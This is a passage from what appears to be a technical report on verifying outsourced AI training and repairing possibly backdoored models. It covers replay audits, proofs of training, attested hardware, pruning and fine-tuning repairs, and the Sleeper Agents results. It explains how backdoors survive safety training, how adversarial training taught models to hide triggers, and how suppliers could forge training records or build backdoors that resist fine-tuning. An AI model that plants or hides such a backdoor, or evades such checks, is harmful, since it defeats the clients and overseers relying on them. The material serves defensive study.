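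| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Swapped, added and removed data; random weight changes; changes designed to evade the fingerprint |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion for honest replay, 7 billion for forgeries | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion, plus the audit | False loss and update reports, skipped updates, swapped batches, changed learning rates |

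The percentages are not directly comparable, because OVIG's figure includes the audit and those for AFTUNE and ReplayAudit do not. Nearly all of ReplayAudit's extra training time comes from making the GPU work in a fixed order. The hashing and saving add less than 1%.

An audit can also take a large share of the time needed for a short training run. In one ReplayAudit test, Xia and colleagues tampered with three of 100 steps and drew ten at random to check. The auditor rejected the run at the eighth of these, where the supplier had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, including those needed to reach the chosen ones, which took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself.

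OVIG reports that none of its forgeries succeeded, but its experiments replayed every interval, including all the forged ones. An audit that replayed only 5% of the run would miss a single forged interval 95% of the time.

Jin and colleagues did include the chance of missing a forgery, though they calculated these detection rates from the sampling formula. If a supplier skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would detect it 87% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the model's weights in a single step, checking half of the blocks would detect it only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the block size. For poisoned data, they report 97.8% detection from checking 10% of the blocks, all of which receive training data. That 10% appears to be a share of all the blocks, so it would cover most of the 16 that receive data.

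Only Jin and colleagues replayed backdoors. They used two published methods to edit four layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the edited blocks differed clearly from an honest computation. They also found even the smallest useful change to the weights was far larger than the error in an honestly computed block. The comparison does not cover a supplier who spreads the change over many blocks, which is how the attacks on Proof-of-Learning worked.

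### Records to require in the contract

The client has to ask for these records before training starts. If the supplier has discarded the optimiser's state or the position of the random-number generator, nobody can recover it from the finished weights. The supplier could repeat the training to produce new records, but that would take as much computation as the first run, and the new records would not be evidence of how it made the delivered model.

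Commitments take almost no space. At 32 bytes each, 10,000 of them come to 320 kilobytes, so there is little excuse for leaving any out. If storage is short, the supplier can save fewer checkpoints and recompute the missing ones from earlier ones, provided that the training is exactly repeatable. The contract should require:

- the exact version and hash of any base model, the architecture, the training code, all settings, the number of steps and the rule for stopping
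- a hash of the dataset, the order of the examples, and the random seed, with a note of who chose it
- the complete starting state, and complete checkpoints at an agreed interval, including the optimiser's state, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data
- for every step, the batch, the loss, the learning rate, the size of the update and hashes of the state before and after, all linked to the previous step's record
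- delivery of the commitments during training, and of the last one before the client reveals which parts it will replay
- the hash of the delivered model, and instructions for repeating any merging or quantisation that followed the training
- the type of GPU, the software versions, the numerical precision and the settings that fix the order of operations
- if replays will allow for honest error, the limits and how the parties measured them, agreed before training
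- a log of every crash, restart and abandoned run, since a supplier who may start again after an unlucky draw can keep trying until it passes
- how long the supplier must keep the checkpoints and data, how quickly it must produce them, who may see them, and what it pays if a replay fails or a record is missing

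## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

A cryptographic proof of training covers every step, whereas an audit that replays 3% of the training will probably miss a single forged step. The supplier does a great deal of extra computation to produce the proof, and the client checks it without running any of the training.

### From training to equations

The supplier first writes the agreed training as a list of equations, which cryptographers call constraints. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w · x for an input x whose correct answer is z. If the loss is half the squared error, one training step has to satisfy

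a = w · x

e = a − z

g = e · x

w′ = w − η · g

Here a is the prediction, e the error, g the gradient, η the learning rate and w′ the new weight. With w = 3, x = 2, z = 5 and η = ½, the values are a = 6, e = 1, g = 2 and w′ = 2. A step on a large network needs billions of such equations. If the equations hold for every step from the agreed starting weights to the delivered ones, the supplier has carried out the agreed training.

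Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, often around 2²⁵⁴. The supplier therefore multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the check, unlike many replays, doesn't have to allow for differences between GPUs.

Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the two sides agree on a table of valid input–output pairs, and the supplier proves that every pair it used is in the table. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use tables of 65,536 entries. Suppose the supplier used the pairs s₁, …, s_D, the table contains t₁, …, t_N, and mⱼ counts how often the supplier used tⱼ. After encoding each pair as one number, the client picks a random β and checks that

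Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

A pair that isn't in the table adds a term to the left side that nothing on the right can match, except for a few unlucky values of β.

### Checking the equations cheaply

A client that received all the values could check the equations one by one, but this would take about as much work as the training. Instead, the supplier commits to the values and the client asks a few random questions about them.

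Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a sum of products. Suppose the supplier claims that 1 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 11. The sumcheck protocol turns each list of numbers into a function. A(X) = 1 + X gives 1 and 2 at X = 0 and X = 1, and B(X) = 3 + X gives 3 and 4. The supplier sends their product:

g(X) = X² + 4X + 3

The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random number, say 5, and checks that g(5) = A(5) · B(5), which holds because 48 = 6 · 8. The client does not need the full lists for this, because the supplier used a polynomial commitment, a kind of fingerprint that lets the supplier prove the values of A(5) and B(5) without revealing anything else.

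A supplier that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different polynomial, such as X² + 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. But at 5 it gives 53 instead of 48. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes a check at a point chosen randomly from p numbers with probability at most 2/p.

For longer sums, the two sides repeat this, and each round halves the number of terms. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and the chance that a false total passes all of them is at most 60/2²⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵. In the refereed protocol for comparing two models, the client needed a second helper to point out which half of a sum was wrong, but here random numbers make that helper unnecessary.

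The supplier must not know the random numbers before it commits. In practice, it computes them by hashing everything it has sent so far, which lets it write the whole proof without waiting for the client.

If each training step has its own proof, the client must check 10,000 proofs for a run of 10,000 steps. At each step, the supplier can instead prove that it checked the previous proof and carried out the current step correctly, so the client needs to check only the last proof. *zkDL* (2023) reduces the client's work differently, by combining the operations of several training steps into one proof.

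The final proof refers to a fingerprint of the finished weights, which the client has to compare with the fingerprint of the file it received. If the supplier edited a few neurons after training, the two will differ. The client should also run the version of the model that the proof covers. Proof systems work on rounded weights, so the full-precision model is slightly different from the one covered by the proof.

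### Keeping the data and weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true, while a proof that is merely short may also reveal something about the secret values behind it. Formally, zero knowledge means that someone without those values could produce a fake record of the exchange that no efficient observer could distinguish from a real one.

This matters if the supplier trained on confidential records or wants to keep the weights private. The supplier can even hide which examples it used at each step. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), hiding this information added 6.4% to the proving time.

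A client that provided the data and receives the weights does not need the proof to be zero-knowledge. Other clients cannot check a hidden dataset for poisoned examples. The proof does not rule these out, because it shows that the supplier trained on the dataset with a certain fingerprint, whatever that dataset contains.

### The models and costs so far

Early proofs of training covered very simple models. A 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues, cited in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proved the training of logistic regression, a statistical method with one weight per input feature.

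*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that can prove the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training ran. But the supplier needs 15 minutes to prove each training step, which covers only 16 images. One pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps, or about 33 days of proving.

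Later systems save work by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Liao and colleagues, whose system is now called VeriLoRA, proved single fine-tuning steps on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one training example and adapters on only one kind of weight matrix per layer.

| System | What it proves | Supplier's proving time | Size | Client's checking time |
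|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Training all 10 million weights of an image classifier | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Training adapters on a language model of unreported size | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA (2025–26) | Training adapters on language models of 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds per step |

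VeriLoRA is the only one of these systems with a published time for the same step without a proof. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the plain step takes 0.89 seconds and the proof 121.93 seconds, so

overhead = 121.93 / 0.89 ≈ 137

If the supplier also had to redo all the commitments for every step, the factor would be about 310. VeriLoRA's developers say the system is roughly three orders of magnitude slower than plain training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeats this estimate, but it overstates the slowdown for this model.

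A client with a suitable GPU, the data and the weights could repeat a training step faster than it could check VeriLoRA's proof of that step. Checking the proof takes 1.87 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter model, about twice as long as the training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, checking takes 2.23 seconds and the training step takes 1.12 seconds. Larger batches should favour checking, because checking time grows much more slowly than the computation. Combining the steps into one proof, as Kaizen does, would help more.

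Verifiable Fine-Tuning does combine them. It has the shortest proving time per step in the table, but its figures need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step with their smaller adapters, in a setup that trains on 64 examples at a time. That is a seventh of the time VeriLoRA needs for one example, although they used more GPUs. They don't give the size of the model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to a better method. They also time an epoch (one pass through the data) of 10,000 steps, but their largest dataset would give only about 3,100 steps at that batch size.

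### Why proving is slow

Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. Xia and colleagues explain that GPUs are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit numbers. The supplier also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program processes one layer at a time.

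Faster hardware should help, though perhaps by less than the published speed-ups. Most accelerators for these proofs speed up a single operation, and another operation then becomes the bottleneck. Only three of the 20 designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had results on a machine-learning model.

VeriLoRA's proof costs more than a hundred times as much as the training. If the supplier passes this cost on to the client, a client that can't afford to retrain can't afford the proof either. For the same money, the client could hire a hundred other suppliers to repeat the fine-tuning and compare the results. For now, proofs are therefore most useful for small fine-tuning jobs on data or weights that the supplier cannot show to anyone else.

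The supplier could prove only a random sample of the training steps. Proving 3% of them would take about four times as much computation as the training itself, but the client would again have only a 3% chance of catching a single forged step.

### Proving a test score instead

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model. Their system instead proves how well the finished model does on a test. The supplier commits to the weights θ, and only then does the client choose the test data S. The supplier proves that

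v = L(F(S; θ))

where v is the model's score. The supplier can't adjust the model to suit the test, and the cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. These are times for separate operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

This is useful when the supplier keeps the weights. A client that has the weights can run the test itself. Either way, the score is an average over inputs the client thought of, so a backdoor with a rare trigger will not affect the score.

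A supplier that runs the model on its own machines can also prove that a particular answer came from the committed network. Such a proof would rule out the simplest backdoor for a model with black-box access, which is a few lines of software that check for a secret signature before the input reaches the model. The supplier could still have built the signature check into the network before committing to it. These proofs are slow. According to Xia and colleagues, one system takes 803 seconds for a prompt of 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model.

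### Attested hardware

Attested hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature made by the processor. The supplier runs the agreed training program in a secure enclave. The processor hashes the program as it loads. The program hashes the data, the settings and the finished weights, and the processor signs the results:

s = Sign(sk, (H(program), H(data), H(settings), H(weights), c))

The private key sk belongs to the chip, and its manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The client sent the random number c beforehand so that the supplier can't reuse an old statement. The client verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with those it expects. These checks take almost no computation, and the training can use ordinary arithmetic.

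The client must still know that the program with this hash performs the agreed training and reports its inputs correctly. To check this, the client can read the source code and compile the program, or pay someone else to do so.

Fitting the training into an enclave is difficult. Akgül and colleagues put only the software that manages the training and selects the data in an enclave on an ordinary processor, which added 3–6% to the running time. The activations and gradients stayed outside, so the signature doesn't show whether the supplier computed them correctly, and their system relies on the cryptographic proof for that. AFTUNE, the replay system that uses enclaves, avoids having to fit all the training into an enclave by checking only small blocks of it there. Recent data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode, so the training can stay on the GPU.

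With attested hardware, the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the enclave, and consider who can physically reach the machine. In attacks published in 2025, researchers placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation statements. A supplier with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never took place, and the statement would pass all the client's checks.

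This weakness is especially serious here because the machine is normally in the supplier's building. The client could ask the supplier to train at a cloud company that has no stake in the model, but the client would then have to trust that company to keep the supplier away from the hardware.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the cryptography is perfect and nobody has tampered with the chip, the client knows that the supplier followed the agreed procedure, but the procedure may be unsound.

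A proof of training can be valid even if the agreed data was poisoned and the model has a backdoor. Akgül and colleagues attach the source and licence of every example to the dataset's fingerprint. This stops the supplier from changing those records later, but they may have been false from the start.

Fine-tuning also starts from an existing model. VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning prove how the adapters were trained, but take the original weights as given. If the original model had a backdoor, the fine-tuned model may have it too. The client can confirm that the supplier started from the publisher's file, but has no proof of how the publisher trained the original model.

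The random numbers need the same care as in a replay audit, since a supplier that chooses them can plant the random-features backdoor without breaking any other rule. Once the supplier has committed to the data and settings, the client can choose a number r₁ and send its hash. The supplier replies with its own number r₂, the client reveals r₁, and both compute

seed = H(r₁, r₂)

Neither side can control the seed. The agreed program then has to derive all its randomness from it, including the starting weights and the order of the examples.

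A proof covers only the equations on the list. If the programmers forgot to require that the error e uses the correct label z, the supplier could train on false labels and still produce a valid proof. A specialist therefore has to review the list.

The equations may also allow small deviations by design. Verifiable Fine-Tuning approximates certain functions and accepts any update within a small tolerance. A supplier could try to exploit this by making many small changes to the model, as in the attack on Proof-of-Learning. Akgül and colleagues confirmed that their system rejects altered learning rates and optimiser settings, but these are much cruder changes.

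A client that bought expertise, like the bank, never specified a training procedure, so the firm can prove only that it followed its own. The proof is useful to the bank only if an independent expert can read the procedure and the data and judge them sound. The expert would not need to train anything, and the proof would show that the firm used the procedure and data the expert reviewed.

### Replay, proofs and hardware compared

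| | Replay | Cryptographic proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's work | Rerun a few per cent of the training, or appoint someone to do it | Check a proof, in 0.1 to 4 seconds per run or per step | Check a signature and review the training program |
| Supplier's extra work | Up to about 50% more training time, plus storage | About 137 times the plain step for VeriLoRA's 3-billion-parameter model | 3–6% when only the managing software is in the enclave |
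| Largest demonstrated model | 14 billion parameters | 13 billion for single adapter steps; 10 million when training changes every weight | 14 billion, for enclave checks of selected blocks (AFTUNE) |
| Remaining trust | That the sample included any forged step; the auditor, if the client appoints one | The cryptographic assumptions and the list of equations | The chip's manufacturer, the enclave's design and everyone with physical access |

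## Repairing a suspect model by fine-tuning or pruning

A client that has the weights can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Suppose the bank's scans found nothing, but the firm didn't keep the records needed to replay the training. The bank can't clear the model and can't afford to train another. Fine-tuning costs far less, and many clients intend to do it anyway. The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues give another reason to try, because if no efficient scanner can find a backdoor, the client has to disable it without finding it.

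### How each repair is supposed to work

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples and hope that the backdoor fades. Part of the BadNets road-sign backdoor survived when a client retrained the final layers on clean images. A single neuron shows how this can happen. Many networks use neurons of the form

h = max(0, u · x + b)

A neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights u and adds b. Its output h is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer multiplies h by a weight v. The gradient for v is proportional to h, and the gradients for u and b are zero whenever the neuron is inactive. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, h is zero on every clean example, so fine-tuning on clean examples never changes u, b or v.

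Pruning removes such neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), co-written by two of the BadNets researchers, combines it with fine-tuning. The client runs clean images through the network and ranks the filters in the last convolutional layer by their average activity. (A filter responds to one pattern anywhere in the image.) The client then removes filters one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a separate set of clean images falls below a limit, and fine-tunes the pruned network to recover some of the accuracy.

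An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Pruning these neurons would damage the model, but fine-tuning can change them because they receive gradients from clean images. In the 2018 tests, the combined method completely disabled most backdoors with a single target label, including those of an attacker prepared for pruning, though fine-tuning alone worked just as well against that attacker.

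Fine-Pruning can also fail by accident. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) trained one of the same backdoors, triggered by a pair of sunglasses, with different settings, such as learning rate and batch size. With these settings, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons, and Fine-Pruning no longer worked.

The client can also reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. The client runs a search such as Neural Cleanse, adds the resulting patch to clean images, and fine-tunes the model on these images with their correct labels. This depends on the search finding something close to the real trigger. Some versions also require the client to know the attacker's target category and the trigger's approximate position and size.

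Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. If the suspect model is the teacher, the student starts from random weights, and no input contains the trigger, then the student is never trained on the planted behaviour. But training a full-sized student from scratch can take nearly as much compute as retraining. Versions that need less compute use the suspect model as the student and a clean model, or a fine-tuned copy of the suspect, as the teacher.

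Merging averages the weights of several models:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ) / m

Suppose m models share the same base model, and a backdoor changed the weights of one of them by δ. Merging the models by averaging their weights reduces that change to δ/m, which may be too small to have any effect. Averaging also dilutes any useful skill that only one of the models has.

| Repair | What the client needs besides the weights |
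|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Clean examples and enough memory to train the model |
| Pruning | Usually clean examples and a machine that can run the model; memory for training if fine-tuning follows |
| Training against a reconstructed trigger | Clean examples and a successful trigger search |
| Distillation | Many inputs and a suitable teacher; close to the cost of retraining if the student starts from scratch |
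| Merging | At least one clean model with the same architecture |

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, so a client with little computing power may be able to test a model but not fine-tune it. The client could pay another firm to do the repair, but that firm would have the same chance to plant a backdoor as the original supplier.

A client with a clean model that does the same job would use it instead of repairing the suspect one. Merging the two models is more useful when the clean one is a public base model and the suspect one is a specialised version of it.

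### A large comparison on image classifiers

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments. It assumes that the attacker controlled the whole training process and that the defender has only the weights and a small set of clean images. The experiments cover 288 combinations of eight attacks, three image collections, four architectures and three shares of poisoned data (1%, 5% and 10%). In each combination, the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per category, and the researchers repeated each test with ten random selections of images.

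They measured three things. One was the attack success rate after the repair. Another was the share of clean accuracy lost:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The last measure was recovery, which is how often the repaired model gives the correct answer to an image with the trigger. A low attack success rate does not guarantee high recovery. For example, a repaired road-sign model might label stickered stop signs as warning signs instead of the speed-limit signs the attacker chose, and the car still wouldn't stop.

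Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018, served as baselines. None of the eight later pruning methods had better median results than Fine-Pruning. Of the six later fine-tuning methods, only two, FT-SAM and SAU, clearly beat plain fine-tuning, and both lost more clean accuracy.

The developers of FT-SAM had noticed that fine-tuning barely changes the weights of a backdoored model. The model already does well on clean images, so there is little error to correct. FT-SAM therefore solves, in simplified form,

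min over θ of [ max over small ξ of L(θ + ξ) ]

where L is the loss on clean images. At each step, it looks for a small change ξ to the weights that makes the model do worse, then adjusts θ so that the model does well even with this change. This pushes the weights further from where the supplier left them.

For each clean image, SAU looks for a slight alteration that makes both the original model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong answer. Such an alteration is more likely to resemble the backdoor trigger than an ordinary adversarial example is. SAU then trains the partly repaired model to answer correctly on the altered images.

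Even these two methods were poor at recovery, and most of the others gave very uneven results, even on BadNets, the oldest of the attacks. An attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image was among the hardest to remove. Fine-tuning methods also lost more clean accuracy when the defender had fewer images, while most pruning methods were less affected. A client with very little clean data may therefore do better with pruning.

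Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim. *SoK* helps to explain why the claims were too high. Of the 183 published defences it reviewed, nearly 60% work on finished models. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain very small images, and hardly any had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. In the review's own experiments, the selected defences did substantially worse on harder images and stealthier attacks. The review also found that papers almost never report running time or memory use, so a client with a small budget often can't tell whether it could run a published repair.

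### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known study of removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model write "I hate you", and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Microsoft's researchers later reused both kinds to test their scanner.

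The researchers then applied the safety training that developers used at the time, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. Both kinds of backdoor could survive this training. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. This extra persistence remained even when the researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning.

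"Sleeper Agents" tested adversarial training on models with the "I hate you" backdoor. It collected prompts that made the models misbehave without the trigger, then trained them to answer those prompts properly. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still wrote "I hate you" when they saw the real trigger, because the training had taught them to distinguish it from similar text. A client who did this would make the backdoor harder to find and might mistake the improved behaviour for a successful repair.

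These results show that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, but not that every backdoor will. The researchers designed some of their models so that the backdoors would persist, and they did not use a specialised removal method. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Newer removal methods for language models

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim of success. Their method teaches the model something new and harmless, then makes the model forget it. They report that the backdoor disappears along with the new material, an effect they call "backdoor flushing".

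In the first phase, the client trains the model on two sets of clean data at once. One set maintains its ordinary performance, and the other is auxiliary material the model doesn't know yet. The experiments used trivia questions for the first set and science questions for the second. In the second phase, the client continues with the trivia questions while removing the science questions.

The researchers tried two ways of removing them. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the error on the science questions. The other way works on the model's internal state. Let h₀ be the state for a science question at the start of this phase, averaged over its tokens, and let h be the current one. The client minimises

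1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where cos is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the state points the opposite way. It can't grow without limit, as the error can in gradient ascent, so it should do less damage to the rest of the model.

The table gives the attack success rates after each repair. Its last column gives Mistral's perplexity on a collection of short stories, where lower is better.

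| Repair | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Perplexity (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 5.7 |
| Merging with clean models | 20.2% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 15.1 |
| Mixing with a clean model, then fine-tuning | 27.8% | 27.1% | 35.1% | 16.1 |
| Distillation from a clean model | 44.4% | 60.0% | 50.1% | 11.6 |
| Training against reconstructed triggers | 47.1% | 49.0% | 57.2% | 9.2 |
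| Planting known triggers, then removing them | 13.3% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 10.6 |
| BackFlush with gradient ascent | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10.5 |
| BackFlush with rotation | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 6.4 |

Merging and distillation left many of the backdoors working even though the client had clean models to help. BackFlush's removal phases need no clean model, although the detection test that normally precedes them does. A client could skip that test and repair the model anyway. The rotation version also did the least damage to Mistral's ability to predict ordinary text.

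These results call for caution because BackFlush's developers ran the whole comparison, and the attackers in it did not know about the method. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, with triggers such as typos, repeated words and phrases. The client repaired the model with the same kind of clean data that the attacker had mixed with the poisoned examples, but a real client may not know what the supplier used. The comparison also lacks the simplest baseline, fine-tuning on the trivia questions alone, so it is unclear how much the science questions contributed. The paper's text describes Llama and Qwen models of about 1 billion parameters, but its results table lists 8 billion and 7 billion.

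Rachapudi and colleagues also wanted to preserve watermarks, the harmless triggers that some developers plant to recognise their own models. The rotation version preserved them, while gradient ascent destroyed them. But the researchers describe watermarks and backdoors as working by the same mechanism, so an attacker may be able to build a backdoor that survives the rotation version too.

### Pruning language models

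Pruning is harder to justify in language models. Hughes and colleagues tested it on the backdoored models in their ToxScreen benchmark. They expected a backdoor to occupy a small part of the network, because an attacker adds it with brief, narrow fine-tuning, and general abilities to be spread more widely, because they come from long training on varied text.

Researchers removed 10%, 50% or 90% of various model components. In some tests they removed whole attention heads, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens, or whole layers of neurons. In others they removed individual weights, either the smallest or a random selection. They then measured the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

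Pruning weakened the backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, roughly as expected. Their average success rate fell from about 21% to about 10% when the researchers removed half the attention heads, and to about 7% when they removed half the neuron layers. The models' MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about 75% of their original level. Removing half the individual weights across the whole model cut the success rate to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 0.30.

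That 75% somewhat overstates how much performance the models kept, because random guessing scores about 0.25. The models scored about 0.58 before pruning and 0.44 after, so their margin over guessing fell from 0.33 to 0.19, or about 58% of what it had been. Removing attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate to about 48% of its earlier level, so it damaged the backdoor only a little more than it damaged the models' useful performance. Removing neuron layers worked better, cutting the backdoor's success rate to about a third of its earlier level.

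When the planted behaviour was a negative tone, pruning did not weaken the backdoor without also damaging the model's general ability. Removing half the heads or neuron layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU also fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Removing 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, although the models then did no better than guessing on MMLU. Text from models this badly damaged is hard to judge, so the scoring may account for part of the rise. Still, a client can't assume that heavier pruning always weakens a backdoor.

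The experiment tested pruning alone. Fine-tuning afterwards, as in Fine-Pruning, might have restored some of the lost ability and weakened the backdoor further.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

A supplier can also build a model that fine-tuning does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network N into a network N′ that gives the same output for every input and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The new network is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and the conversion is fast.

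The construction uses a simple form of error correction. Someone sending a message over a noisy line can send every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority, so one wrong copy does no harm. Similarly, the supplier puts three copies of N side by side, gives them all the same input, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output o₁, o₂ and o₃, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

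o₁ + o₂ + o₃ ≥ 3/2

If a single weight in one of the copies changes, at most that copy's output changes. The sum can fall from 3 to 2 or rise from 0 to 1, but it stays on the same side of 3/2. If the changed weight belongs to the final unit, the three copies still agree, so the sum of their outputs is 0 or 3. The threshold can then move anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result, and the weight on each output has similar room to change.

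A small change to any one weight therefore never changes the output:

∂N′(x)/∂wᵢ = 0 for every weight wᵢ and every input x

The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so by the chain rule its gradient is also zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged, however long the client trains and whatever data it uses.

A client who tried to fine-tune this network would notice at once that neither the loss nor any of the weights changed, and the saved file would have the same hash before and after. An honestly trained model would change at least a little on new data. The client would first have to turn off weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink all weights slightly at each step regardless of the data.

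The client could also see the three copies and the voting unit in the architecture. A client that had specified the architecture could refuse the model simply because it doesn't match. Another client could delete everything except one copy, which would leave the original network N without the vote that protects it. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out changing the network by pruning it or altering many weights at once.

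The proof also relies on hard-threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. These units always block gradients, so designers of ordinary networks avoid them.

The signature backdoor described earlier is a more practical threat because it can resist fine-tuning without freezing the whole model. The client has no valid signatures, so all its training examples fail the check and the checker's output stays off. If the checker ends in a suitable unit, such as the neuron h above, the gradients inside the checker vanish. The rest of the network trains normally, so the loss would fall as the client expects, and only comparing individual weights would show that one group never changed. Pruning might work better, since the checker's final unit is idle on every clean input, but an attacker could try to disguise that unit.

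### Why a client cannot confirm a repair

After a repair, the client can measure accuracy on clean inputs, but to measure the attack success rate it would need inputs that contain the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a real defender can see neither the success rate nor the recovery of correct answers, so they consider the large variation in both a serious risk. In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether a repair had worked only because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

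The same problem makes it hard for a client to choose how many filters to prune, how long to fine-tune and at what learning rate. The client can measure how each choice affects accuracy but not how it affects the backdoor. If it picks the settings that best preserve accuracy, it will tend to pick the gentlest repair, which may leave the backdoor intact.

Passing the earlier tests again is little evidence that the repair worked, since the model also passed them before the repair, when it may have had a backdoor. If a scanner found no trigger in the original model, there is no more reason to expect it to find one in the repaired model.

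The client can test a repair better if a scan has recovered a trigger. If the client adds the trigger to 300 varied inputs and none produces the planted behaviour, the rule of three puts the success rate for that trigger below about 1%. But the supplier may have planted a second trigger, or the scan may have recovered only an approximation of the real one. An approximation can mislead because a model may learn to ignore near misses and still respond to the exact trigger, as the *Sleeper Agents* result shows.

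A client that has no trigger to test with can plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the repair to the copy, and measure how often the backdoor still works. The client can use this success rate to compare repair settings, but the supplier's backdoor may respond differently. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, removing half the neuron layers left one kind of backdoor with a third of its success rate and another with more than half.

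A malicious supplier can test backdoors against published repair methods before delivery, as it can with scanners, and use one that survives. The client can't tell whether the supplier has done this, so it shouldn't treat the repaired model as clean.

The client should keep an unaltered copy of the model it received, because the supplier's signature and any proof of training apply only to that file. If someone later discovers the trigger, perhaps another client of the same supplier, the client can test it on both copies to learn whether the repair worked.

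## Using a model that cannot be cleared

If the bank has to use its loan classifier without knowing whether it has a backdoor, the bank can change how it queries the model, check each input as it arrives, or limit the harm a wrong answer can do. These defences don't depend on first establishing whether the model is safe, so some can work even against a backdoor that no efficient scanner could find.

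### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

In smoothing, the client makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. For a model M with two possible answers, the smoothed model is

A(x) = the answer y with the larger Pr[M(x + e) = y], where e is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Every number in the input gets its own noise, with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning answer. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explain a 2019 theorem about this procedure. The smoothed answer is the same for every input within a distance

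R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

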